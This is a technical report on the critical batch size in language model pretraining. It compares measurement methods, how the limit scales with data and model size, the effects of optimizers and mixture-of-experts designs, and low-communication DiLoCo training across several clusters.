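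The "near zero" estimate is only as precise as the batch sizes used in the experiment. The smallest branch at the start of training used a batch size of 64 documents, about 262,000 tokens, so the experiment could not distinguish a limit of 200,000 tokens from one of 2,000. Late in training, the experiment used whole multiples of the base size from 1 to 8, so a reading of 4,096 documents means the limit was between 4,096 and 5,120, assuming the test was sound.

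### What a short branch can detect

Two billion tokens is a short test when batches are large. A branch takes 477 steps with the base batch, 119 with 4,096 documents, and only 60 with 8,192. Changing the batch size also disrupts Adam's running estimates, so the loss jumps at first and takes time to recover. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that longer branches might give a higher critical batch size. They also have to assume that a branch that has caught up after 2 billion tokens will stay level for the rest of the run.

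The tolerance of 0.01, which they describe as arbitrary, is a more serious problem. Let P be the amount by which 2 billion tokens lower the loss when the batch is very small. On the 2018 curve, a branch with batch size B makes 1/(1 + B/B_crit) of that progress, so it ends up behind by

P × B / (B + B_crit)

Early in training, P might be 0.05. A branch is then 0.01 behind when B is a quarter of B_crit, which is close to the 20% definition. Later, when P is 0.02, the same 0.01 tolerance allows a batch as large as B_crit. Once P is below 0.01, a branch that made no progress would still pass.

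The loss does fall that slowly in long runs. If it drops by 0.1 over 200 billion tokens, 2 billion tokens account for only 0.001, a tenth of the tolerance. At that stage the branches can still show whether a larger batch with a higher learning rate damages the model, but not whether it wastes data. Some of the growth that Merrill and colleagues measured may therefore come from the flattening of the loss curve. Aach and colleagues make the related argument that the test checks whether the loss recovers without counting the extra data, and so comes closer to measuring the maximum stable batch size.

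Errors in the learning rate bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because a badly tuned branch does worse than a well-tuned one would at the same batch size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* notes that the method assumes square-root scaling of the learning rate. In the paper's growing-batch run, square-root scaling left visible bends in the loss curve at the later batch size increases, and the developers found that an exponent of 0.53 gave a smoother curve than 0.5. When the batch size quadruples, the higher exponent gives a learning rate only 4% above the one from square-root scaling.

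The shape of the rule could matter more. The best learning rate stops rising as the batch approaches the useful limit, and in the formula that McCandlish and colleagues fitted in 2018, the exponent has already halved at the turning point. Square-root scaling could therefore give the largest branches too high a learning rate. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* reports that the right rule also differs between directions in parameter space, shifting from square-root toward proportional scaling as the curvature rises relative to the noise. In one experiment, the batch grew 16-fold partway through a run. Keeping small-batch updates in the sharpest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of the resulting loss gap over the next 8% of training. A branch that only multiplies a global learning rate by √k cannot make this correction.

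Merrill and colleagues also trained the 1B model on 608 billion tokens twice, with fixed batches of 1,024 and 4,096 documents (the larger is about 17 million tokens). The larger batch took a quarter of the steps and ended with a slightly lower loss, 2.596 against 2.606. After another 50 billion tokens, during which the learning rate fell to zero, the larger batch had the slightly higher loss, 2.551 against 2.549. These are single runs, with learning rates set by a scaling rule rather than tuned separately. Still, a difference of 0.002 after more than 600 billion tokens is much better evidence than a branch of 119 steps, and it supports the claim that a batch of 17 million tokens raises the loss very little in a long run. It does not show how much larger the batch could have been.

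### The noise scale as a proxy

Estimating the noise scale takes much less compute than either direct measurement. For the OLMo models, Merrill and colleagues compared the gradients of single documents with those of batches of 64, averaging over 4,096 batches at each checkpoint. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size measured from the branches. The two changed over training in a similar way for the 1B model, but not for the 7B model. They concluded that the noise scale is not a reliable proxy for the critical batch size.

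Aach and colleagues reached a milder conclusion from a broader set of experiments. They trained 178 language models, 180 image classifiers and 75 diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. For each of several target losses, they recorded how much data each run needed to reach it, kept the best learning rate for each batch size and computed B_20. They also measured the noise scale during these runs.

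In the language models, the noise scale and B_20 both rose to about a million tokens as the loss fell, though the noise scale was lower than B_20. At a given loss, neither varied much with model size.

Both studies found that the noise scale underestimates the critical batch size of language models, that the critical batch size grows during training, and that model size has little direct effect on it. They differ on how large the underestimate is and on whether the noise scale follows the right trend. It did in Aach and colleagues' language models but not in OLMo 7B.

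In the 2018 theory, the noise scale predicts B_crit, which is about five times B_20. Aach and colleagues' main comparison uses B_20, so even a perfect noise scale would look about five times too high. The apparent overestimate for image classifiers is roughly what the theory predicts, and it largely disappeared when they allowed an overhead of 50%. They call the 50% threshold the original definition, but in the theory it corresponds to only about half of B_crit.

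For language models, the correction makes the noise scale look like a worse proxy. If the noise scale is below B_20, it is less than a fifth of B_crit whenever the baseline is small. A developer who stopped adding clusters when the batch size reached the noise scale would give up much of the available speed-up.

Aach and colleagues suggest that the gap is much larger in the OLMo measurements because Merrill and colleagues used a looser definition of the critical batch size. This can be only part of the explanation, because the noise scales also differ, and they don't depend on that definition. In Aach and colleagues' runs, which used 20 billion tokens, the noise scale rose to between half a million and a million tokens. For OLMo, a noise scale three orders of magnitude below the plateau would be about 17,000 tokens, or four documents, even though OLMo had trained on far more text and the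 noise scale normally rises during training.

The learning rate may contribute to the gap. When Aach and colleagues raised the learning rate of one language model by factors of 8 and 16, the measured noise scale changed by nearly a factor of ten. Runs that were well tuned for their batch size followed nearly the same path, even when their batches differed by a factor of 16. The ratio between the two batch sizes used for the measurement made little difference, so Merrill and colleagues' use of single documents is a less likely cause. Neither group tested the other's models, and the size of the gap remains unexplained.

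Both sets of measurements use the raw gradient, before Adam rescales it, so they do not describe the noise in the update that the model receives. For language models, the noise scale is safest to use as a rough lower bound on the critical batch size, or to follow changes within one well-tuned run. It does seem to depend less on the random seed than direct measurement does. When Aach and colleagues repeated their image-classification runs with a different seed, the noise scale hardly changed, while the critical batch size varied by a small factor, most of all at the lowest losses.

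### How far the direct measurements agree

The two direct measurements are 1.3 million tokens for Zhang and colleagues' largest model and 17 million for OLMo 1B, which is about the same size, but they aren't directly comparable. The first is a B_20, which converts to a B_crit of 5.7 million. The OLMo measurement was also taken much later in training, after 503 billion tokens instead of 24.6 billion. Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data. If that holds over a range twenty times longer than they tested, their B_20 would be about 6 million tokens at 503 billion tokens of training, and their B_crit about 26 million.

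The OLMo figure falls between those two values. It was measured late in the run, and the average over the whole run would be lower. If the limit had grown with the square root of the tokens processed, the average would be two thirds of the final value, or about 11 million tokens, which is still between the two values. The agreement is loose, because the range is wide and the OLMo branches test for something slightly different. But it suggests that the 13-fold gap between the published figures comes more from differences in definition and training length than from a conflict between the experiments.

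Training to a target loss is the most useful method for estimating how many clusters can shorten a run, because it is the only one that measures how the number of steps falls as the batch grows. The fitted values of a and c predict the steps and data needed at any batch size, as well as the minimum number of steps. The branches cover much longer runs and a larger model, but they give only one threshold per checkpoint. Neither method has direct results here for a model with more than 7 billion parameters, so any figure for a frontier model depends on how the limit changes with scale.

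## What raises the critical batch size

Frontier models train on hundreds of times more text than the models in most of these experiments, often with newer optimizers and mixture-of-experts designs. These differences can all raise the critical batch size, and therefore the number of clusters that can usefully share a run. The effect of training data is the best documented, while model size has surprisingly little effect.

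### Separating data from model size

Developers usually give larger models more text, so a comparison of ordinary runs can't show which of the two raises the limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran three sets of experiments:

- Model and data grew together, at about 20 tokens per parameter.
- The model stayed at 302 million parameters while the data grew from 1.7 to 24.6 billion tokens.
- The data stayed at 3.07 billion tokens while the model grew from 151 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

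The table shows the results when both grew together. The values of B_crit come from the fitted curves.

| Parameters | Training tokens | B_20 (tokens) | B_crit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.38 million | 1.1 million |
| 151 million | 3.1 billion | 0.49 million | 1.7 million |
| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 0.71 million | 2.8 million |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 0.97 million | 4.0 million |
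| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 1.3 million | 5.7 million |

With a constant amount of data, B_20 grew only as N^0.087, so making the model eight times as large raises it by just 20%. With a constant model size, more data raised B_20 about as much as in the table. In a summary for general readers, Zhang and colleagues give this growth as D^0.47, so eight times the data raises B_20 by a factor of 2.7.

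The two exponents are slightly inconsistent. If model size contributed N^0.087 on top of D^0.47, B_20 should have grown with an exponent of about 0.56 when both increased together, but the exponent was 0.47. Either model size has almost no separate effect, or data has a slightly weaker effect than the formula implies. In both cases, data accounts for nearly all the growth.

Other design choices made little difference. Quadrupling a model's size by adding layers gave the same curve as quadrupling it by widening the layers. Training on passages of 512 to 4,096 tokens also gave similar curves, which matters because the main experiments used only 512.

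### Why more data allows larger batches

Zhang and colleagues offer a separate theoretical argument for each finding. Their argument for model size relies on a known result about very wide networks. If the developer scales the initial parameters and learning rates suitably, widening the network eventually stops changing how its loss falls during training. The curve of steps against batch size and the critical batch size must then stop changing too. The theorem doesn't give the width at which this happens, so it can't show that any particular model is wide enough.

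The argument that more data raises the critical batch size uses linear regression, where the mathematics is tractable. The model processes D examples once, in batches of B, with a constant learning rate γ (gamma). Its final error consists mainly of error left over from the starting point, which shrinks as the steps carry the parameters further, and error from noise in the examples. For a given D, both parts depend on γ and B only through the ratio γ/B.

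When noise matters enough, the best ratio falls as D grows. A longer run has more opportunity to correct the starting error, so it can afford gentler, less noisy progress. A developer can lower the ratio by reducing γ or by enlarging B. Enlarging B has the advantage of reducing the number of steps, and since γ already has a fixed upper limit for stability, there is a largest batch that still gives the best ratio:

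B* ∝ D^(1 − p/min(q, 2p + 1))

Here p describes how quickly the variance of the inputs falls from one direction to the next, and q describes how quickly each direction's contribution to the answer falls. For example, with p = 2 and q = 4, B* grows as the square root of D. If q is no larger than p, the starting error dominates and the best batch is a single example, regardless of the amount of data.

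Zhang and colleagues say the exponent lies between 0 and ½, but their formula allows values up to almost ⅔. The formula is good support for the claim that the limit grows with data, but it doesn't predict the exponent of 0.47 for a language model, which is far from linear and trains with Adam.

### From 25 billion tokens to 15 trillion

The published formula for the data effect is

B_20 = 22.91 × D^0.47

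A table caption in the paper gives D in billions of tokens, which must be a mistake. With D in billions, the formula for B_20 gives a batch of 103 passages of 512 tokens each, or about 53,000 tokens, for a training run of 24.6 billion tokens, whereas the experimental value was 1.3 million. With D in millions, it gives about 2,650 passages, or 1.36 million tokens. If B_20 and D are both in tokens, the formula becomes B_20 ≈ 17.8 × D^0.47.

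The law gives a B_20 of about 9 million tokens for a run of 1.4 trillion tokens, and 28 million for a run of 15 trillion. These runs are 57 and 610 times longer than the longest run in the experiments, which used 24.6 billion tokens, and the experiments covered only a 14-fold range of data. When extrapolating this far, a small error in the exponent greatly changes the predicted B_20. Starting from the same value at 24.6 billion tokens, an exponent of 0.40 would give 18 million tokens at 15 trillion, and 0.55 would give 46 million.

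The definition of B_20 adds another uncertainty. The baseline adds the same 307 passages to every model's B_20. They make up 41% of the smallest model's B_20 but 12% of the largest model's, which hides some of the growth. A power law fitted to the table's B_crit column has an exponent of about 0.62 and matches all five values to within 8%. Extending that fit to 15 trillion tokens gives a B_crit of about 320 million, and a B_20 of about 64 million if the baseline is negligible. The same five curves can support a limit of either 28 million or 64 million tokens at that scale.

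More data raises the limit on batch size, but it also increases the number of steps a run needs. By the published law, ten times as much data allows batches about three times as large, so a run at B_20 needs 3.4 times as many steps. Additional clusters can therefore take on only part of the extra work.

### Other evidence on the growth with data

Schaipp approached the question from a different direction, fitting his three-term formula to runs that tested several batch sizes for each amount of data. The original project had consumed nearly a million GPU hours. The fit gives an optimal batch size, which produces the lowest loss from a fixed amount of data, of 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens. He also lists earlier formulas for the optimum, including those of *Power Lines* and a 2024 study by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The optimum should lie below the critical batch size, so these formulas provide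 a rough check:

| Quantity | Exponent | 24.6 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion | 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B_20, published law | 0.47 | 1.4 million | 9 million | 28 million |
| B_20, from the B_crit fit | 0.62 | 1.2 million | 15 million | 64 million |
| Optimum, three-term formula | 0.566 | 0.5 million | 5 million | 19 million |
| Optimum, *Power Lines* (passages of 2,048 tokens) | 0.383 | 0.6 million | 3 million | 7 million |
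| Optimum, DeepSeek (2024) | 0.688 | 1.2 million | 20 million | 100 million |

In all the formulas, the useful batch size grows with data but less than proportionally. Near the scale of the experiments, the three optima differ by a factor of about 2.4. At 15 trillion tokens, they differ by a factor of 14 and DeepSeek's optimum exceeds both estimates of B_20, so at least one of these extrapolations must be wrong.

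Schaipp also found that the batch sizes that waste no more than 5% of the compute typically span a factor of about four. His simplified formula for the loss is symmetric around the optimal batch size on a logarithmic scale, so the largest of these is about twice the optimum. For a run of 15 trillion tokens, that would be a batch of 38 million tokens. The published law gives only 28 million for a batch that wastes 20%, which should be larger than one that wastes 5%. This is some reason to think the published law underestimates the limit for long runs, although Schaipp's formula also involves a long extrapolation.

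When Schaipp applied his formula to the three settings of Zhang and colleagues, the curve of steps against batch size again changed with the amount of data but barely with model size. The agreement on data is useful because the runs used to fit Schaipp's formula lowered their learning rates in the conventional way, while Zhang and colleagues kept theirs constant. The agreement on model size is weaker evidence because the three-term formula assumes that the effects of batch size and steps don't depend on the model, so it could hardly have produced another result. Another known weakness is that the fit implies a large enough model could predict text with no error, which is impossible with real language.

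The OLMo measurements of Merrill and colleagues fit the law less well. The critical batch size they measured doubled between 168 and 503 billion tokens of training, while the law predicts an increase of about 70%. For both OLMo models it then leveled off at around 17 million tokens, which a power law does not do. Their test became easier to pass as the loss flattened, but that should have raised later measurements, so it doesn't explain the plateau. The plateau may be real, or the square-root rule may have set the learning rate too high for the branches with the largest batches. If the plateau is real and lasts, a run of 15 trillion tokens would gain little from batches much larger than those that suit a run of half a trillion.

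### The batches developers use

Developers already use batches of this size. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports a batch of 63 million tokens for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that DeepSeek trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At Nvidia, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, took 25 million tokens as their standard batch and tested batches up to four times as large. The table compares some of these batches with the published law:

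| Run | Training tokens | Batch | B_20 by the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4, 8 billion parameters, first phase | 6.3 trillion | 2.1 million | 18 million |
| LLM-jp-4, mixture of experts, first phase | 6.3 trillion | 4.2 million | 18 million |
| Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, standard batch | 3 trillion | 25 million | 13 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 15 trillion | 63 million | 28 million |

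The batches range from about a ninth of the predicted limit to more than twice the limit. A developer's successful use of a batch size shows that training was stable and the result acceptable, but not that the batch was efficient, because a run that wastes data still produces a working model. Measuring the waste would require training the same model to the same loss with smaller batches, which is too expensive at this scale.

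A developer can also have good reasons to accept the waste. If the 2018 curve holds and B_20 is 28 million tokens, raising the batch size from 28 to 63 million tokens requires about 21% more data but 47% fewer steps. A company with plenty of text and a deadline might well choose that. Khona and colleagues say they treat batch size mainly as a systems question, pushing it as high as quality allows so that their GPUs lose less time to communication.

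DeepSeek-V3 is therefore consistent with the published law, with the steeper version and with a lower limit. It does show that batches of more than 10 or 20 million tokens are usable. Small batches are equally weak evidence of a low limit. LLM-jp-4's developers may have had too few chips for a larger batch, or may have preferred efficiency to speed.

### Why the optimizer matters

An optimizer raises the critical batch size only if it saves a larger share of steps at large batches than at small ones. If it saves a third of the steps at every batch size, each run is shorter, but returns start to diminish at the same batch size.

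Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, raises the critical batch size. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 151-million-parameter model without it, the results were slightly worse with batches of 64 passages, and the gap grew with each doubling of the batch.

Preconditioning has a similar effect. It rescales the gradient so that training progresses at similar speeds in the steep and flat directions of the loss. For example, a loss might have a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in the other. Plain gradient descent must keep its learning rate below 0.02, or it will overshoot by more each step in the steep direction. With a rate of 0.01, it removes 1% of the remaining error in the flat direction per step and needs 459 steps to remove 99%. Even a noise-free gradient doesn't help much, because the steep direction still limits the learning rate.

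Newton's method, the textbook form of preconditioning, divides each direction's step by its curvature. It can halve the error in both directions at every step, which removes 99% of it in seven steps. But its steps in the flat direction are 50 times as long for the same gradient, so they also amplify noise. Once progress stops, that noise leaves 66 times as much variance as with gradient descent, and a batch 66 times as large removes the excess. The run then uses about as much data as gradient descent but takes about a 66th of the steps.

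Preconditioning therefore helps most when batches are large, and can do harm when they are small. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* proves that, for any large enough amount of data, there is a two-direction problem on which gradient descent does better than Newton's method with single-example batches but worse with one enormous batch, even when both methods use the best possible learning rate and momentum.

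Language models have far too many parameters for Newton's method, so developers use cheaper approximations. AdamW rescales each parameter separately and ignores how parameters vary together. The optimizers below work on whole weight matrices instead:

- Shampoo tracks how gradients vary together across the rows and columns of a matrix, and uses this to rescale the update.
- SOAP uses the same information to rotate the gradient into better coordinates, and then applies Adam there.
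- Muon keeps no such statistics. It adjusts each update matrix so that it moves the parameters about equally far in all of the matrix's main directions.

Muon needs less memory than AdamW, and SOAP needs considerably more. This matters for small clusters, since each has to hold a whole replica.

### AdamW, Muon and SOAP at large batches

According to Schaipp, a 2025 study by Essential AI showed that Muon allows larger batches than usual. Two comparisons from 2026 add detail, one with small models and careful tuning, the other with large models and much less tuning.

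In its small comparison, *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* covers five optimizers at batch sizes from 128,000 to 2 million tokens. Each optimizer was tuned separately at each batch size, and each run used about 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP had the lowest loss at batch sizes up to 1 million tokens, by as much as 0.012 nats (the standard unit of loss). At 2 million tokens, Shampoo had the lowest loss, followed by Muon, 0.0037 behind, and SOAP, 0.021 behind. At 512,000 tokens, Muon had beaten Shampoo by 0.0035.

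For a run of that length, Zhang and colleagues measured a B_crit of 1.1 million tokens with Adam, so the largest batch was well into diminishing returns. Even there, the matrix-based methods differ only slightly, but the differences mean that a critical batch size measured with one optimizer can be wrong for another. A developer who wants to use more clusters may also have to change optimizers.

Khona and colleagues worked at a scale closer to production. They trained an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, on 1 or 3 trillion tokens. AdamW became unstable and less efficient as they enlarged the batch beyond 25 million tokens, whereas Muon and SOAP remained stable up to 100 million. The table shows test scores, in percent, for the 30-billion-parameter model after 3 trillion tokens:

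| | AdamW, 25 million | Muon, 25 million | Muon, 50 million | Muon, 75 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 54.5 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 55.6 |
| Coding, average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics, average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 |
| Common sense, average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.6 |
| Approximate steps | 119,000 | 119,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |

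Muon with a batch of 75 million tokens scored about as well as AdamW with a batch a third that size, or slightly better, and took roughly a third as many steps. These step counts assume that the batch was at full size from the start. By the published law, 75 million tokens is almost six times B_20 for a run of this length, and a conventional model trained with AdamW should need about twice the minimum data at that batch size.

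Muon's scores still fell when the batch grew from 25 to 75 million tokens, by 2.6 points on MMLU-Pro and one point on mathematics. On the 72-billion-parameter model, after 1 trillion tokens of training, Muon with a batch of 50 million tokens reached a lower loss than AdamW with 25 million. It scored 4.5 points higher on coding but 3.2 points lower on mathematics. These are single runs, and test scores are noisier than losses, so differences of a point or two mean little.

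A larger concern is that Khona and colleagues didn't retune the learning rates at each batch size. They matched the typical size of the updates across optimizers and then applied the square-root rule. In the tests with small models, that rule did worse for Muon at batch sizes of 1 and 2 million tokens than leaving the settings unchanged. If the rule also set AdamW's learning rate too high at 50 or 75 million tokens, that would explain some of the instability. Khona and colleagues hypothesize instead that AdamW's running estimates of gradient size become unreliable when the gradient has little noise.

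SOAP needed fixes before it worked at these batch sizes. The standard version updates its coordinates only about every ten steps and leaves the current gradient out of the update. With a batch of 12.5 million tokens, this made the loss of a 621-million-parameter model oscillate before settling, and training of the 8-billion-parameter model failed. Updating the coordinates at every step with the current gradient removed the problem, which shows that an apparent limit on batch size can come from a software fault. With a further change to how it estimates the gradient statistics, the fixed version did slightly better than Muon.

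Neither comparison measured a critical batch size for Muon or SOAP. Both support the view that these optimizers have a higher critical batch size than AdamW, perhaps two or three times as high in the Nvidia runs, but a proper estimate would require counting the steps needed to reach a fixed target, with tuning at every batch size.

### Letting the batch grow during a run

The critical batch size rises during training, so a developer can start with small batches and enlarge them later. This technique, batch warmup, wastes less data early on, but it doesn't raise the critical batch size at any given point in training.

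Merrill and colleagues tested it on OLMo 1B, doubling the batch at the points where they had measured a higher limit. The run needed 43% fewer steps than one with a constant small batch and ended with a slightly better loss. The schedule accounts for the saving:

| Stage of the run | Batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| First 168 billion tokens | 4.2 million | 40,000 |
| 168 to 503 billion | 8.4 million | 40,000 |
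| 503 to 658 billion, including the final drop in learning rate | 16.8 million | 9,000 |
| Whole run with warmup | growing | 89,000 |
| Whole run with a constant small batch | 4.2 million | 157,000 |

The first quarter of the text takes up 45% of the steps, so starting with small batches adds a lot of training time. A constant batch of 16.8 million tokens would take only 39,000 steps, and Merrill and colleagues' run with that batch ended with a loss just 0.002 higher than the small-batch run's. Warmup is better for getting the best model from a given amount of data, but a developer who wants to finish as soon as possible would do better to start with large batches, or at least to enlarge them early.

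Warmup also affects how many clusters a developer can use. If each cluster's share of the batch stays the same, this schedule needs four times as many clusters at the end as at the beginning. The extra clusters can either do other work until the batch grows or process part of the early batches. In the second case, every cluster has a smaller share, and communication takes up more of each step.

Khona and colleagues used a much faster warmup. They started with batches of 2 million tokens and kept doubling the size until it reached 50 or 75 million, over a number of steps that didn't depend on the length of the run. They credit this warmup with part of Muon's advantage, but only the runs with large batches used it. The comparison of Muon at 50 million tokens with AdamW at 25 million on the 72-billion-parameter model changes the optimizer, the batch size and the schedule all at once, so it can't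 show how much the warmup contributed. Their comparison of Muon and SOAP at up to 100 million tokens used no warmup, so stable training at that size doesn't require it.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the layers contain a large number of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. If the model sends each token to k of its n experts, and spreads the tokens evenly, then each expert receives

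B_expert = B × k/n

Khona and colleagues cite a typical arrangement in which each token uses eight of 256 experts, so each expert processes one thirty-second of the batch. If the batch is 63 million tokens, each expert processes about 2 million, which would be a modest batch even for a small conventional model. In Nvidia's 72-billion-parameter model, each token uses six of 512 experts, so each expert processes only about 590,000 tokens from a batch of 50 million.

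The experts often hold more than 90% of the parameters, so most of such a model trains on batches far smaller than the full batch. But the limit for the whole model doesn't rise 32-fold, because the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and any experts that all tokens share still process the entire batch. Khona and colleagues expect these parts to reach their limit first.

The limits for the experts and the shared layers could be far apart. For a rough estimate, suppose each expert followed the published law as a separate model would. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, an expert that receives one token in 32 processes about 470 billion, for which the law gives a B_20 of 5.4 million tokens. The experts would then reach their limit when the batch for the whole model was about 174 million tokens, while the shared layers would reach theirs at 28 million. Experts don't learn independently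 of the rest of the model, so the true limit could lie between these figures or outside them.

This makes DeepSeek-V3's batch size of 63 million tokens less surprising, but also less informative about conventional models. The scaling laws come mostly from models that use every parameter for every token, and Khona and colleagues didn't train matched pairs of the two designs to the same loss. A mixture-of-experts model can probably use more clusters than a conventional one trained on the same text, but no one has measured how many more.

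## Clusters that synchronize only occasionally

The limits described so far apply to clusters that exchange gradients at every step. In local-update training, each replica takes many steps alone before the replicas combine their results. This makes slow connections between clusters matter much less, and larger batches work better. However, the model gets worse as the number of replicas grows, and most measurements of this effect stop at eight replicas.

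### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It adapts ideas from federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe the procedure, which repeats the following round:

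1. All K replicas start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each replica takes H steps alone on its own data, using an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW.
3. Each replica subtracts its starting parameters from its final ones, which gives its displacement.
4. The replicas exchange their displacements and compute the average, Δ.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, uses Δ to update the shared parameters, and every replica starts the next round from the result.

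The simplest outer update would be θ + Δ, which just averages the replicas' parameters. DiLoCo adds momentum, so that each round also continues the movement of earlier ones:

m ← μm + Δ

θ ← θ + η(Δ + μm)

Here η (eta) is the outer learning rate, m is the accumulated movement, and μ (mu) is usually 0.9. If every round produced the same Δ, m would build up to 10Δ and the shared parameters would move by 10ηΔ per round. With η = 0.4, that is four times the replicas' average movement.

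The replicas exchange about as much data per synchronization as in ordinary training, but only once every H steps. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. To keep the chips computing 80% of the time, ordinary training needed a connection of 569 gigabits per second, whereas DiLoCo needed 16 with H = 100 and about 6 with H = 300. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet with H = 100. The clusters typically computed for 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

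In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) reduced the demands on the network further. Their replicas synchronize a few layers at a time, continue training while the data travels, and send only four bits per parameter. For a 1-billion-parameter model, this cut the total data exchanged by a factor of 400 compared with ordinary training, and the final loss with two replicas was about the same.

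DiLoCo needs extra memory because each replica also stores the shared parameters and the outer momentum. Douillard and colleagues say this adds two thirds to the memory used by the parameters and Adam's running estimates. A cluster can keep most of the extra data in ordinary computer memory, so the increase needn't rule out small clusters.

### Why local steps are not one large batch

In ordinary training, eight clusters with 65,536 tokens each produce the same update as one cluster with 524,288. DiLoCo loses this equivalence because, after the first local step, the replicas compute their gradients at different parameter values.

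If the loss is quadratic, the noise doesn't depend on the parameters, and the replicas use plain gradient descent, then averaging their parameters after H steps gives exactly the same result as H steps with the combined batch. This holds because the gradient of a quadratic loss is a linear function of the parameters, so the average of the replicas' gradients equals the gradient at their average point. Real losses aren't quadratic, and the longer the replicas train alone, the further they drift from the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

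With Adam, averaging the replicas after even a single local step is not equivalent to ordinary training, because each replica rescales its own noisy gradient before the averaging. A simpler method that uses only the sign of each gradient entry shows the same effect. If two replicas compute gradients of 3 and −1 for the same parameter, ordinary training averages these to 1 and takes a full step. With local updates, the replicas take full steps in opposite directions, which average to zero.

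The replicas' displacements are nearly perpendicular to one another. Douillard and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It started at about 0.1, stayed near 0 for most of the run and ended at about −0.1. The average of K perpendicular displacements of equal length is 1/√K as long as each one, which is 35% for eight replicas and 9% for 128. This shrinkage may be why Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate rises with the number of replicas.

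Longer rounds add to the penalty, but slowly. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a 178-million-parameter model on eight replicas and got a loss of 2.950 with H = 30 steps between synchronizations and 3.008 with H = 240. Charles and colleagues varied H from 1 to 300 and found that larger models tolerate long rounds better. Synchronizing at every step (H = 1) gave the worst results, so DiLoCo at that setting is a different and worse method than ordinary training.

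### What batch size means in DiLoCo

With several local steps per round, "batch size" can refer to four different quantities. The table gives them for eight replicas that process 65,536 tokens each per step, with H = 30:

| Quantity | Formula | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One replica, one step (the local share) | b | 65,536 |
| All replicas, one step | B = K × b | 524,288 |
| One replica, one round | H × b | 2.0 million |
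| All replicas, one round | H × K × b | 15.7 million |

Researchers usually report the global batch, B, because it determines the number of steps, whether the replicas synchronize at every step or at every thirtieth. But in DiLoCo each local gradient uses only b tokens, so it is as noisy as a gradient from a batch of that size, and averaging happens only at the end of the round. The round's total of 15.7 million tokens doesn't correspond to an ordinary batch either, because the replicas used it over 30 successive steps. A critical batch size measured in ordinary training therefore doesn't carry over to DiLoCo under any of the four meanings.

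### Experiments with up to eight replicas

Charles and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of DiLoCo with ordinary training. They trained seven models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on the C4 web text, aiming for 20 tokens per parameter, with one, two, four and eight replicas and H = 30. For every combination they searched for the best learning rate, batch size and outer learning rate. They then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which were too expensive to tune. The table shows some of the final losses:

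| Parameters | Ordinary training | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 180 million | 2.950 | 2.943 | 2.957 | 2.981 | 3.019 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not trained |

More replicas meant a higher loss at almost every model size, but the gap shrank as the models grew. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9% above that of ordinary training at 35 million parameters and only 1.1% above it at 2.4 billion. With two replicas, the loss was slightly lower than that of ordinary training from 2.4 billion parameters on. The larger models also trained on more text, so these results don't show whether the gap shrank because of model size or the amount of data.

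The runs in each row also differ in batch size, since Charles and colleagues chose the best one for each number of replicas. Their fitted formulas seem to count batches in passages of 2,048 tokens. On that reading, they give the following for the 2.4-billion-parameter model and its 48 billion tokens:

| Training method | Best global batch (tokens) | Share per replica | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 million | | 240,000 |
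| DiLoCo, 1 replica | 0.34 million | 0.34 million | 143,000 |
| DiLoCo, 2 replicas | 0.49 million | 0.25 million | 98,000 |
| DiLoCo, 4 replicas | 0.67 million | 0.17 million | 72,000 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 0.71 million | 0.09 million | 68,000 |

Training with eight replicas took less than a third as many steps as ordinary training, but the loss was about 1% higher. In a single formula covering all model sizes and replica counts, the best global batch size grows as K^0.34, where K is the number of replicas. Using eight times as many replicas therefore roughly doubles the best global batch size and cuts each replica's share to about a quarter.

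Much of the gain appears with only one replica. One-replica DiLoCo is ordinary training with an extra momentum step every 30 steps. It averages nothing and saves no communication, yet its best batch was about 1.7 times as large as ordinary training's. Charles and colleagues also found that doubling or quadrupling the batch hurt ordinary training badly but barely affected one-replica DiLoCo. This part of the gain comes from a better optimizer, as with Muon, so a developer with one large data center can get it too.

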